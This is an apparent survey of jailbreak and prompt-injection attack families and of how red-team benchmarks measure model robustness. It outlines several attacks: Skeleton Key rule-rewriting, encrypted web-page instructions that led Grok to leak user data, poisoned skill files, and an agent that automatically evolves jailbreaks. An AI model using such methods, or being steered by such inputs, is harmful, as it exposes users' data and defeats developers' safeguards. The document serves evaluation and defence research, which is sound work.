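| Jan 2024 | A catalogue of persuasion techniques | Framing |
| Feb 2024 | Sensitive words drawn as character art | Encoding |
| Apr 2024 | Crescendo | Conversation |
| Apr 2024 | Many-shot jailbreaking | Length |
| Jun 2024 | Skeleton Key | Framing, conversation |
| Aug 2024 | A programming language for composing attacks | Several, by search |
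| Nov 2025 | Requests written as poetry | Framing |
| Feb 2026 | Classical Chinese prompts refined by a program | Language, search |
| Aug 2026 | Encrypted instructions on web pages | Encoding, source |
| Oct 2026 | Jailbreaks placed in an agent's skill files | Source |
| Nov 2026 | An invented research project combined with tool calls | Framing |

Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes an attack in which the user asks the model to add to its rules, so that it answers dangerous requests with a warning instead of refusing them. The user can then ask for forbidden material directly, whereas Crescendo requires an indirect approach. In tests during April and May 2024, Skeleton Key worked on seven models from six companies, across subjects from explosives to self-harm. It worked on GPT-4 only if the attacker could write the system message,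 which most products do not allow. Microsoft told the other developers about the attack before publishing and added detection to its own filters.

An attack from August 2026 used encrypted instructions against assistants that can run code. According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, researchers at the security firm Adversa hid instructions as ciphertext, which a filter processes as meaningless characters. The assistant decrypted the text with its own code tool, and the model then treated the result as more trustworthy than the same words in a prompt.

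Adversa used the technique on Grok as a prompt injection. When a user asked about a web page, Grok sent the user's private data to the page's author. On Gemini, Adversa used it as a jailbreak and also had the answer encrypted, so an output filter could not read it. Adversa told xAI, Grok's developer, on June 3 and had received no reply by late August. Google does not accept jailbreaks under its vulnerability disclosure programme, but the success rate on Gemini had fallen by August, and Adversa could not determine why. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that another attack that week got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak a password.

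### Why the supply continues

Nobody can check every input in advance. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|ᵏ different texts of k tokens. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 allows (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ texts of only 50 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, and even deliberate attacks mostly fail. In two public competitions whose entries they collected, about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. But a developer can train a model on only a tiny sample of the possible texts and must rely on that training to generalise, while an attacker needs to find only one input where it doesn't.

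New abilities also give attackers new places to put instructions. Many-shot jailbreaking became possible only once models had long contexts, and Adversa's attack needed an assistant that could run decryption code. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in another survey titled *SoK*, catalogue 116 distinct jailbreak attacks. They find attacks on an agent's planning, tools, stored memory and messages to other agents, as well as attacks aimed at chat. Text that an attacker plants in memory during one session can take effect in a later one.

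*Poisoned Skills* (2026) measures the effect of one such channel, skill files, which are reusable instructions that an agent loads when it starts. With harmless files loaded, the tested models complied with an average of 0.5% of plainly worded prohibited requests. With a jailbreak in the file, the average rose to 45%, and the most vulnerable model complied with 68.9%. An attacker must first get the file installed, and these figures don't measure how easy that is.

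Safety training for a new ability, such as tool use, can lag behind the ability itself. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes an attack that places a request in a relevant research setting and uses tool calls. It succeeded on 72% to 86% of requests to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although many older fixed attacks no longer work on frontier models. According to the paper, developers teach models to refuse harmful conversation mostly in settings without tools, and teach them safe tool use mostly on agent tasks, so neither kind of training covers harmful conversation conducted through tools well. Newer models may have closed this gap.

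Meanwhile, finding attacks takes less human labour than it used to. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) converted 47 published jailbreaks into programs and gave them to a coding agent. The agent ran each attack on four target models, read the transcripts of its failures, rewrote the program and tried again. It kept a new version only if the average ASR rose. It improved 44 of the 47 attacks, and their mean ASR rose from 18.8% to 47.3%. These figures come from the same 50 requests the agent used for tuning, so some of the gain could have been specific to those requests. Ma and colleagues therefore froze a selection of the strongest attacks and tested them on 50 other requests. On three models the agent had never attacked, the evolved versions averaged 64.6%, compared with 37.5% for the strongest originals.

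A fix tends to block one method of attack without removing the underlying weakness, so attackers look for another. The news article *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* compares this to putting a barrier beside a dangerous bend in a road instead of banking the curve. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on data from the first month of a ten-month period in 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the following nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They sampled much of their data from JailbreakChat in proportion to users' votes, so it reflects which prompts people were sharing and only approximates what they sent to models. The figures also don't show how much of the rise came from attackers avoiding defences and how much from ordinary changes in which jailbreaks were popular.

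The LLMail-Inject contest offers a more direct sign of displacement. Damianakis and Psounis found that participants, who could adapt to the defences they faced, favoured kinds of attack that are relatively rare in the standard benchmarks.

### Are the new families new?

Every attack in the table after April 2024 changes something an earlier attack had already changed. The encrypted web page combines disguised text with planted instructions, and researchers had described both by February 2023. Poetry is another invented setting for a request. Attackers therefore seem to have been recombining a small stock of ideas for years.

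That observation is weaker than it looks, because almost any attack would fit under one of seven broad headings. A better test breaks attacks into parts without deciding beforehand how many parts there should be. Ma and colleagues did this with the 65 attacks their agent had kept and counted 364 distinct mechanisms after removing duplicates. Many of these recur from one attack to another. When the agent merged two existing attacks, the result beat the stronger of the two by an average of 10.7 percentage points. An attack's central idea can evidently remain useful long after the attack itself stops working. One method that replaced words with emoji had fallen to a 0.5% success rate, but it reached 60.5% after the agent kept the emoji and rebuilt the procedure around them.

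PIAtlas suggests the same about prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis gathered more than 440,000 attack texts from twenty public datasets and labelled thousands of them. Attacks usually combined several techniques from only a few of their six classes. They describe poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memory and messages between agents as new channels for attacks built in familiar ways. To test whether the classes reflected real structure, they had a program group attack texts by how they were built, without using the labels. Agreement between its groups and the labels was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, so the classes capture some real structure but miss or misplace a good deal.

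There is also decent evidence of real novelty. *RedDarwin* had a separate mode in which the agent proposed attacks without starting from a particular parent, and the ten it produced averaged 83.2% on the development models. The agent could still see the existing attacks, though, and its newly designed ones share mechanisms with them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) extracted tactics from real users' conversations and found that the most common ones made up only a small fraction of the total, so a short list of families would miss much of the variety.

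Piet and colleagues' detector offers a practical way to tell the two cases apart. When they retrained it every week on its own past verdicts, with no new human labels, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages. This works when each week's attacks resemble the previous week's, as the human-written prompts of 2023 mostly did. It fails when an attack is completely different, because the detector labels the attack harmless and is then trained on that wrong label. Optimised strings like GCG's were that different, and a method that tests whether a suspicious prompt can get a model to comply with known harmful requests was better at finding them. Attacks have therefore changed gradually for long periods, with occasional jumps.

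Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, dispute that there is an escalating arms race. They measured features such as vocabulary, readability and compressibility in more than two million conversations, including some from hacking events. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and in the one large dataset with usable dates, users' messages did not become more complex over time.

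Creo and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak undermines much of this conclusion. They counted an attempt when an automated scorer rated the user's messages as toxic, and a success when it rated the replies as toxic too. A polite request for dangerous chemistry, or one in cipher, would probably have counted as normal conversation. Text complexity is also a poor measure of novelty, since a new trick can be short and simple. The study does support a narrower point, that ordinary users seem to need only simple language. Creo and colleagues also warn that researchers could develop more sophisticated attacks for others to copy.

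For a defender, the two readings differ less than the dispute suggests. Even if nobody ever invented another mechanism, the 364 would still form about 66,000 pairs and nearly 8 million triples. Most combinations would be useless, but a search program can try a great many, so recombination alone could keep producing attacks that no existing test contains. The recombination reading does offer defenders some hope, because training a model against the known mechanisms might protect it against combinations it has never seen. With a truly new mechanism, defenders would have no examples to train against.

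### What would show the supply drying up

Ecologists use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how many remain undiscovered, and the same reasoning applies to attack families. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen kind is roughly f₁/n, where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 1,000 successful attacks included 20 families with a single example each, the chance that the next success came from an unknown family would be about 2%. If that chance kept falling as testers collected more attacks, it would suggest that there were fewer new families left to find.

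The estimate assumes that future attacks come from the same source as past ones, and a new model ability breaks that assumption. Convincing evidence would therefore have to cover several releases that added abilities. It would also need a classification fixed in advance, since anyone can broaden the categories afterwards to fit an unexpected attack. Damianakis and Psounis rightly present the coverage of their six classes as a hypothesis that a future attack could falsify, and they state criteria for adding a class. A modern version of the frozen-detector experiment would also help. If a detector trained on one year's attacks still caught nearly all of the next year's, few of the later attacks could have been new in an important way.

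Rising costs would be weaker evidence, because a model can become very expensive to break in the areas its developer guards most closely while recombined versions of old attacks still work elsewhere. On the AI Security Leaderboard, the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the two that held up. Yet Ma and colleagues' agent got harmful answers from GPT-5.6 Sol on all 50 of its test requests, within four queries each. These results are compatible because the leaderboard tested for a reliable way to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, while the agent worked through a general list of harms and could use a different attack for every request.

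## How a red-team suite is built from attack families

A red-team suite combines a set of goals, a set of attack families and a judge to measure how well a system resists attack. In most suites the tester applies every attack to every goal, and so can see whether a weakness is tied to one method of attack or to one kind of request.

Two suites from 2024 became models for later ones. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) ran 18 attack methods against 33 models with up to 510 goals, after finding that earlier papers had used at least nine different test set-ups. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) used only 100 goals but published the attack prompts so that others could rerun them. The main current example comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that maintains AI benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues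 (2026) describe how they built the suite and report its results on eight open-weight models.

### The threat model and the goals

The threat model comes first because it determines which attacks belong in the suite. In v1.0, the attacker sends one text prompt, reads one reply, and has no access to the model's weights or system prompt. This excludes multi-message attacks such as Crescendo and attacks involving images or tool-using agents, so a good score on v1.0 is no evidence that a model resists them.

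Maple, Yucel and colleagues drew their goals from about 12,000 public practice prompts in AILuminate, MLCommons's general safety benchmark. They sent the prompts to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two, which suggested that a harmful answer was possible. They then ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had answered safely, because an attack can only break a safeguard that works. From the top 75 in each harm category, two reviewers picked 24 that were short, clear and easy to transform, giving 264 goals across eleven categories. The team left out a twelfth category, specialised advice such as medical or legal questions, because AILuminate requires only a disclaimer there, which someone using a jailbreak would ignore.

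This procedure makes the goals useful for detecting an attack's effect, but they are not a random sample of harmful requests. The resulting rates apply to these 264 goals, and a different selection rule could have produced quite different rates.

Mazeika and colleagues worried more about whether their goals were harmful at all. They removed requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as writing encryption functions. They also checked whether a model's answer would add anything to what a web search finds. One of the researchers searched for answers to 20 goals from each of several lists, and found answers to half of the AdvBench goals but to none of HarmBench's "contextual" goals, which come with a supporting text that the answer has to use.

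A suite also needs to vary goals and attacks independently. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found that the prompts in one released attack collection all contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string at the end. A detector could score well on it by recognising the request. The study rebuilt the collection with 850 different requests and also ran each request without the string.

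### Choosing families and variants

Testers who pick attacks without a rule tend to pick famous ones. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, the design document for v1.0, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) warn that well-publicised styles then crowd out less visible ones and give a misleading picture of robustness. They sort single-prompt attacks by how they work, into eight categories and seventeen more specific mechanisms. Each prompt belongs to exactly one mechanism, so different organisations can count coverage in the same way. The categories roughly match attack families as defined here. The v1.0 suite implements twelve attacks, with at least one from each category, but does not cover every mechanism.

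*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) groups similar attacks, tests each on the target models, and keeps the effective ones to represent their groups. This saves a great deal of computing, but it drops attacks that fail on current models even if they would work on future ones.

The tester must then choose variants. For v1.0, the team tried each attack's documented settings on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept the settings with the highest ASR. A paper from May 2026 with the same lead author explains what a suite loses this way. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that one configuration cannot represent a whole family, because other variants may break different goals. They propose two metrics to report alongside the ASR:

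Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

Union Coverage = goals broken by at least one variant ÷ all goals

The first metric is 0 when all variants do equally well and approaches 1 when the best variant is far above the average. The second is the share of goals an attacker can achieve by trying every variant.

Two attack families were tested on 100 HarmBench goals. In PAIR, an attacking model rewrites the request after each refusal. The PAIR variants combined three sets of instructions for the attacking model with one, two or three rounds. Bijection learning teaches the target model a letter-substitution code through examples, then sends the request in that code. Its 36 variants differed in how many letters the code changed and how many examples came before the request.

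| Family and model | Best variant | Variant Sensitivity | Union Coverage | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 0.43 | 88% | 19 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 0.31 | 93% | 18 |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 0.80 | 100% | 19 |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 0.84 | 43% | 26 |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 0.86 | 85% | 33 |

The union of variants therefore broke 18 to 33 percentage points more goals than the best single variant. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 17% figure alone would leave out more than half of the goals that at least one variant could break.

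To the objection that the best variant's ASR is the right figure because it shows what an attacker can do, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal reply that an attacker can also switch variants. They are right, but their experiment probably overstates how much the variants complement one another. The union of bijection variants had 36 tries at each goal and the best variant had one, so some of the gap could come from repetition alone. Giving the best variant 36 tries would separate the two effects.

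The best bijection result on Mistral-7B, an ASR of 81%, came from a variant whose code left all 26 letters unchanged, so the model received the request in plain text. The paper gives no ASR for the requests on their own, so readers can't tell how much of the 81% came from the attack. All the models tested were small and open-weight, and frontier models may behave differently.

### The unaltered baseline

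In v1.0, each model receives every goal twice, once as written and once in disguise, and the same judge scores both. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate at baseline − safe-response rate under attack

Across all eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% at baseline to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The categories that models guarded best on plain requests lost the most:

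| Harm category | Baseline unsafe | Unsafe under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The baseline shows that models nearly always refused plain requests about violent crime and that the attacks undid much of this. Without it, violent crimes and sexual content would look about equally well protected. The samples are small, though. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses out of 192 (24 goals on eight models).

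The average gap also differed between smaller and larger models. It was about 21 points for the three models with up to 31 billion parameters, which implies that it was roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than at baseline. Maple, Yucel and colleagues can't yet tell whether these models recognised the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or gave answers that the judge misread.

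One of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped generate one attack and select the settings for the others, so its gap may be too large. The team noticed this only after the run. For the next version, they plan to check every candidate model against a list of the models used to build the suite.

### Harmless look-alikes

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so a suite also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. The tester can then count how many of these the model wrongly refuses. Chao and colleagues wrote one harmless request for each of their 100 harmful goals. For example, they matched a request for a fake-charity business plan with a request to describe businesses that had illegally used charitable donations.

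Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. Without that result, it would have seemed very well defended, because three of the four attacks in the suite succeeded on at most 3% of goals against it. Vicuna was far easier to jailbreak but refused only 9% of the harmless requests. JailbreakBench flags a model or defence only if it refuses more than 90% of them, so many products that refuse too often to be useful would pass.

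The v1.0 suite has no harmless requests in the same disguises as its attacks, which is one reason its negative gaps are hard to interpret. A developer could train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever the request inside. Adding such harmless requests would show whether a model was reacting to the disguise or to the goal. Maple, Yucel and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

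### Fixing and validating the judge

The tester should choose the judge before the main run and check it against human labels on responses to the same attack families, because its errors can vary by attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) checks six common judges in this way, using the same underlying language model for every judge that needs one. Chao and colleagues compared six candidates on 300 labelled examples and found that agreement with people ranged from 56% for a phrase check to 90.7% for Llama-3-70B. They chose Llama-3-70B and barred entrants from using it to develop their attacks or defences. The tester should also keep response length fixed, because Mazeika and colleagues found that changing it could move the ASR by up to 30 points under the phrase checks of the time.

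The v1.0 judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating harmful conduct as acceptable and one for giving practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation. On a human-labelled sample, the judge missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable responses.

Those error rates cannot apply to the benchmark run. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable responses would produce an unsafe rate of 37.9% even if every response were acceptable, but the reported rate under attack was 18.65%. The labelled sample must have been harder to judge than the run as a whole, perhaps because it contained fewer plain refusals, so nobody can use its error rates to correct the headline figures. The team warns against treating the unsafe rates as precise and relies more on comparisons between models. It also dropped the only attack in one category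 because the judge could not score it properly, so the published results cover eleven attacks in seven of the eight categories.

### Three totals from the same results

In this invented example, a suite has four attack families and ten goals, and each family gets one attempt per goal. A 1 marks a successful attack.

| Family | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
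| Role play | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Long conversation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Task splitting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Cipher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| At least one family | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

Ten of the 40 attempts succeeded, so the average ASR is 25%. Role play had the highest ASR of any family, at 40%. At least one family succeeded on eight of the ten goals, or 80%.

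The average estimates how often an attack succeeds if the attacker picks a family at random, which few attackers do. The worst-family rate applies to an attacker who has learned the best method and uses it for everything, so it is the closest of the three to measuring the risk of a universal jailbreak. The 80% figure applies to someone who wants one particular answer and keeps changing methods until one works.

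Now suppose a second model also has an average of 25%, but all four families succeed on goals 1 and 2, two succeed on goal 3, and none succeeds on any other goal. Its worst family scores 30%, and only 30% of its goals fall to any family. The average doesn't distinguish the two models, but the second fails on only three requests, which its developer could investigate one by one, while the first fails on most requests when somebody tries a few methods.

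The three figures also respond differently to a fix. If the first model's developer blocks role play completely, the average drops from 25% to 15% and the worst-family rate from 40% to 30%. The share of goals that at least one family achieves drops only to 60%, because other attacks still achieve goals 1 and 2. This share cannot fall as the tester adds families, so it is comparable only between models tested with the same attacks and the same number of attempts.

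### A suite in use: Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran four families of automated attacks against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 goals in ten harm categories. The study first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added results for Fable 5.1 on two of the families. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

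| Family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which explores many rewordings and drops weak ones | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR, on part of the goals | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Six fixed disguises, such as ciphers and set role-play text | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

A pooled ASR can mislead when one family makes up most of the attempts. The six fixed disguises each ran on every goal, for a total of 46,956 attempts, or 70% of all attempts against Opus 4.8. That model's ASR is 2.0% across all four families but 6.2% without the disguises. Franco avoids this problem by reporting each family separately and comparing all three models only on tree search and persuasion.

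At least one attack family broke between 8.5% and 16.8% of the 7,826 goals on Opus 4.8. The study doesn't report the exact share, but its counts give this range. Tree search alone broke 667 goals, so the share is 8.5% if every other success repeated one of those goals. It is 16.8% if the 1,315 successes across all four families were all on different goals. For Fable 5, the same reasoning gives 5.0% to 7.9%.

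Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under tree search comes largely from answering less often. Across tree search and persuasion, Fable 5 returned some text to 56.1% of prompts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Returning no text is a good defence if the model does so only for harmful requests, but the study had no harmless look-alikes to test this. Under persuasion, though, Fable 5 kept a clear lead even among prompts that got a reply.

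The choice of judges affected the absolute rates too. The original abstract of *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* reported worst-family rates of 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5, based on a majority vote of three judges. The revised figures are 8.5% and 5.0%. One of the original judges had confirmed at least 99% of the responses it saw, so in practice a response needed only one more vote to count as a success.

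Franco concludes that these models remain "reliably breakable". That is fair for an attacker who will accept any of the hundreds of harmful answers the suite collected, but for an attacker with a particular goal, even the strongest attack family failed more than nine times in ten. The study tested the models without the filters and monitoring of a production system, which would probably lower the attack success rates. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less reliable than the one between the first two models because the later round used a different attacking model.

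### Holding families back

A developer who knows which attacks are in a suite can train against them, so a good score may not carry over to other attacks. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist GCG, an attack that appends computer-optimised strings. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against that model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, its closest competitor of the same size. The trained model's resistance to dissimilar attacks such as PAIR improved less. A suite containing only GCG would have made the training look far more general than it was.

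The remedy is to keep some attack families out of training and use them only for testing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this can matter for detectors of malicious prompts, although it held out whole data sets instead of attack families. Each detector's score was the chance that it ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector for one model scored 0.996 on new prompts from familiar data sets and 0.912 on data sets it had never seen, so its ranking errors rose from about 0.4% to 9%. Across four models, the score fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

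Fomin attributes part of this to shortcuts. Many of the data sets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could do well by recognising which data set a prompt came from.

A held-out attack family is a hard test for a detector only if the family works differently from those used in training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector four times, leaving out a different attack family each time. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false positives. But all four families were attempts to extract a model's system prompt, so each held-out family may have resembled the other three.

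Suites differ in what they hold back. HarmBench splits its goals into 100 for development and 410 for testing, but its attacks are public. MLCommons keeps the identity of its attacks, the disguised prompts and the code private, and lets authorised auditors inspect them. But it took its v1.0 attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so developers may well have trained on the same methods without knowing they were in the suite. Once a tester shows a developer which prompts worked, that attack family can no longer test how a model handles unfamiliar attacks, and the tester needs a new one.

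### Adding attacks, and how suites age

JailbreakBench shows how quickly an attack can stop working. Its hand-written family used a single template, the most popular one from the website JailbreakChat. The template worked on 90% of goals against Vicuna but on none against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was so well known. Another attack in the suite, which combined a hand-made prompt with random search, still succeeded on 78% of goals against GPT-4, so testing with the old template alone would have made GPT-4 look secure.

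Publishing a suite speeds up this ageing, but it also lets other researchers check and reuse the prompts. Chao and colleagues released theirs partly so that developers could train on them. A model trained on those prompts may resist them better, but its score on the same suite is then weak evidence of its resistance to other attacks.

New attacks appear faster than testers can add them to any suite. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 258 jailbreak papers between 2022 and 2024, and more than 200 catalogued attacks. Adding all of them would take a lot of work and distort the average, since most old attacks fail on current models. If the tester in the invented example added four obsolete families that never succeeded, the average would fall from 25% to 12.5% without any change to the model. The worst-family rate would stay at 40%, and the share of goals broken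 would stay at 80%.

A new family is worth adding if it works in a way the suite doesn't yet cover, or if it breaks goals that nothing else in the suite breaks. The second reason can also justify keeping a family that looks weak. The cipher in the example has the lowest ASR of the four, but it is the only attack that breaks goal 5, and dropping it would lower the share of goals broken from 80% to 70%. If a family has added nothing on several generations of models, testers can run it less often, then return to running it regularly if a new model turns out to be vulnerable to it.

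In its FAQ for v0.5, MLCommons said it planned regular updates after v1.0 to add new attack techniques. Each update makes results harder to compare with earlier ones. The average Resilience Gap for text models was 19.8 points in v0.5 and 7.57 in v1.0, but the models, goals, attacks and judge all changed, so the drop is not evidence that models became safer. The three smaller models in v1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the v0.5 average.

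## How the rate depends on the attacker's effort

Two testers can run the same goals against the same model with the same judge and report very different success rates because one tried harder. An attacker can try harder by repeating an attack or by adapting it to the defence. The effect of repetition follows a simple formula, so testers can often predict it from a sample. There is no such formula for adaptation, so testers can learn its effect only by attacking the defence.

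### Repeated tries at one goal

Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the result of one try has no influence on the next. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. An attacker who needs only one success therefore gets it with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and the chance passes one half at the 69th try. After 392 tries the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁹², which is where the earlier figure of 98% for Generation Exploitation came from. A developer who tests each goal once would report a rate of 1%, even though an attacker who uses a script to make 392 tries would reach 98%.

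The chance of a false alarm from the judge grows with the number of tries by the same formula. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 1,000 tries at a goal the model always refuses.

The formula also assumes that the tries differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that one of their experiments had broken this assumption. Their attack sent the same text every time, and they had turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so 100 tries amounted to one try repeated. Nobody could have spotted this by reading the responses, which were all genuine. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each goal and dividing by the number of tries. After they turned the randomness back on, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests. A low ratio suggests that the same try was repeated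 but doesn't prove it, because a filter that blocks every try with the same stock message also produces identical responses.

### When some goals never yield

A suite reports an average over many goals, and the average for one try is a poor predictor of the average for many tries. The table compares two invented systems that both have an ASR of 1% on a single try. In the first, each try succeeds 1% of the time, whatever the goal. In the second, tries at nine goals in ten always fail, and tries at the rest succeed 10% of the time.

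| Tries per goal | Every goal yields 1% of the time | One goal in ten yields 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 10.0% |

The right-hand column levels off at 10% because the attacker has already succeeded on every goal where success is possible. For a given average chance of success per try, any variation between goals lowers the rate over many tries, because repeat successes on an easy goal add nothing.

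The spread also makes it risky to estimate the chance per try from a rate over k tries. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a post from a company that makes testing software, gives the formula p ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/k) for this estimate. Applied to the bottom right cell of the table, the formula gives 0.027%, about 1/37 of the true average.

Zhang and colleagues attacked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, on 100 goals with 100 tries each, under two defences. SAGE, which asks the model to assess each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of tries. Llama Guard 3, a separate filter, stopped 95.6%. Judged by single tries, SAGE looks about twenty times better. Yet over 100 tries per goal, the attacker broke 12 goals under SAGE and 10 under Llama Guard. If every goal had been equally vulnerable, the formula would have predicted about 18 and 99.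 Llama Guard's failures must have been concentrated on a few goals that the attacker broke repeatedly, while SAGE's were rare but spread across more of the goals.

The success rate over many tries depends on how many goals have almost no chance of success on each try, and a change of settings can alter that number without moving the average single-try rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two Llama 2 models under 49 randomness settings. The rate on a single try stayed near 20% for all but the most random settings, but the rate over 49 tries climbed as randomness increased. Many goals became slightly harder to achieve, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. These changes cancelled out on a single try, but over 49 tries the small chances added up and outweighed the slight losses.

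### Best-of-N sampling and its power law

The best-known measurements of how repeated attempts affect the success rate come from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack makes small random changes to a request, such as altering capitals, and resends it until a judge flags an answer as a successful jailbreak or the attack reaches its limit on tries. They tested 159 HarmBench requests and read every flagged answer. With a limit of 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.6% for Sonnet when each request was sent once, unchanged.

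Most of that gain came early. The rate on Sonnet was already 41% after 100 tries. On GPT-4o, 100 tries cost $9 and reached a rate of 50%. When the team resent prompts that had worked, they worked again only about 20% of the time, so the attack had not found prompts that reliably jailbreak the model. Both models are now old, and these rates are not evidence about current ones, but the way the rate rose with more tries led to a lot of later work.

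That shape was close to a power law:

−log(ASR) ≈ a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Once the attacker has achieved most goals, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share not yet achieved, so under this law that share shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of tries grows tenfold. With b = 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase roughly halves it.

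This is odd, because the repeated-tries formula predicts something much faster. For a single goal, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with the number of tries. If each try succeeds half the time, the chance that nine tries all fail is one in 512. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that each individual request in Hughes's data did follow the exponential curve, and that the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

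Suppose the chance p that a single try succeeds varies from goal to goal, spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the average is one half. The share of goals not yet achieved after k tries is then the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all values of p, which is 1/(k + 1). That share is 10% after nine tries, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every goal had the same chance of one half, the share after nine tries would be 0.2%.

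If a goal has chance p of being broken on each try, k tries will probably break any goal with p well above 1/k and leave most goals with p well below it. The share of goals still unbroken after k tries is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k, so the curve shows how many very hard goals the suite contains. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). They also explained why Llama 3 8B was an exception in Hughes's data. Its unbroken share fell faster than any power law because none of the goals were very hard for the attack, which broke them all within the budget.

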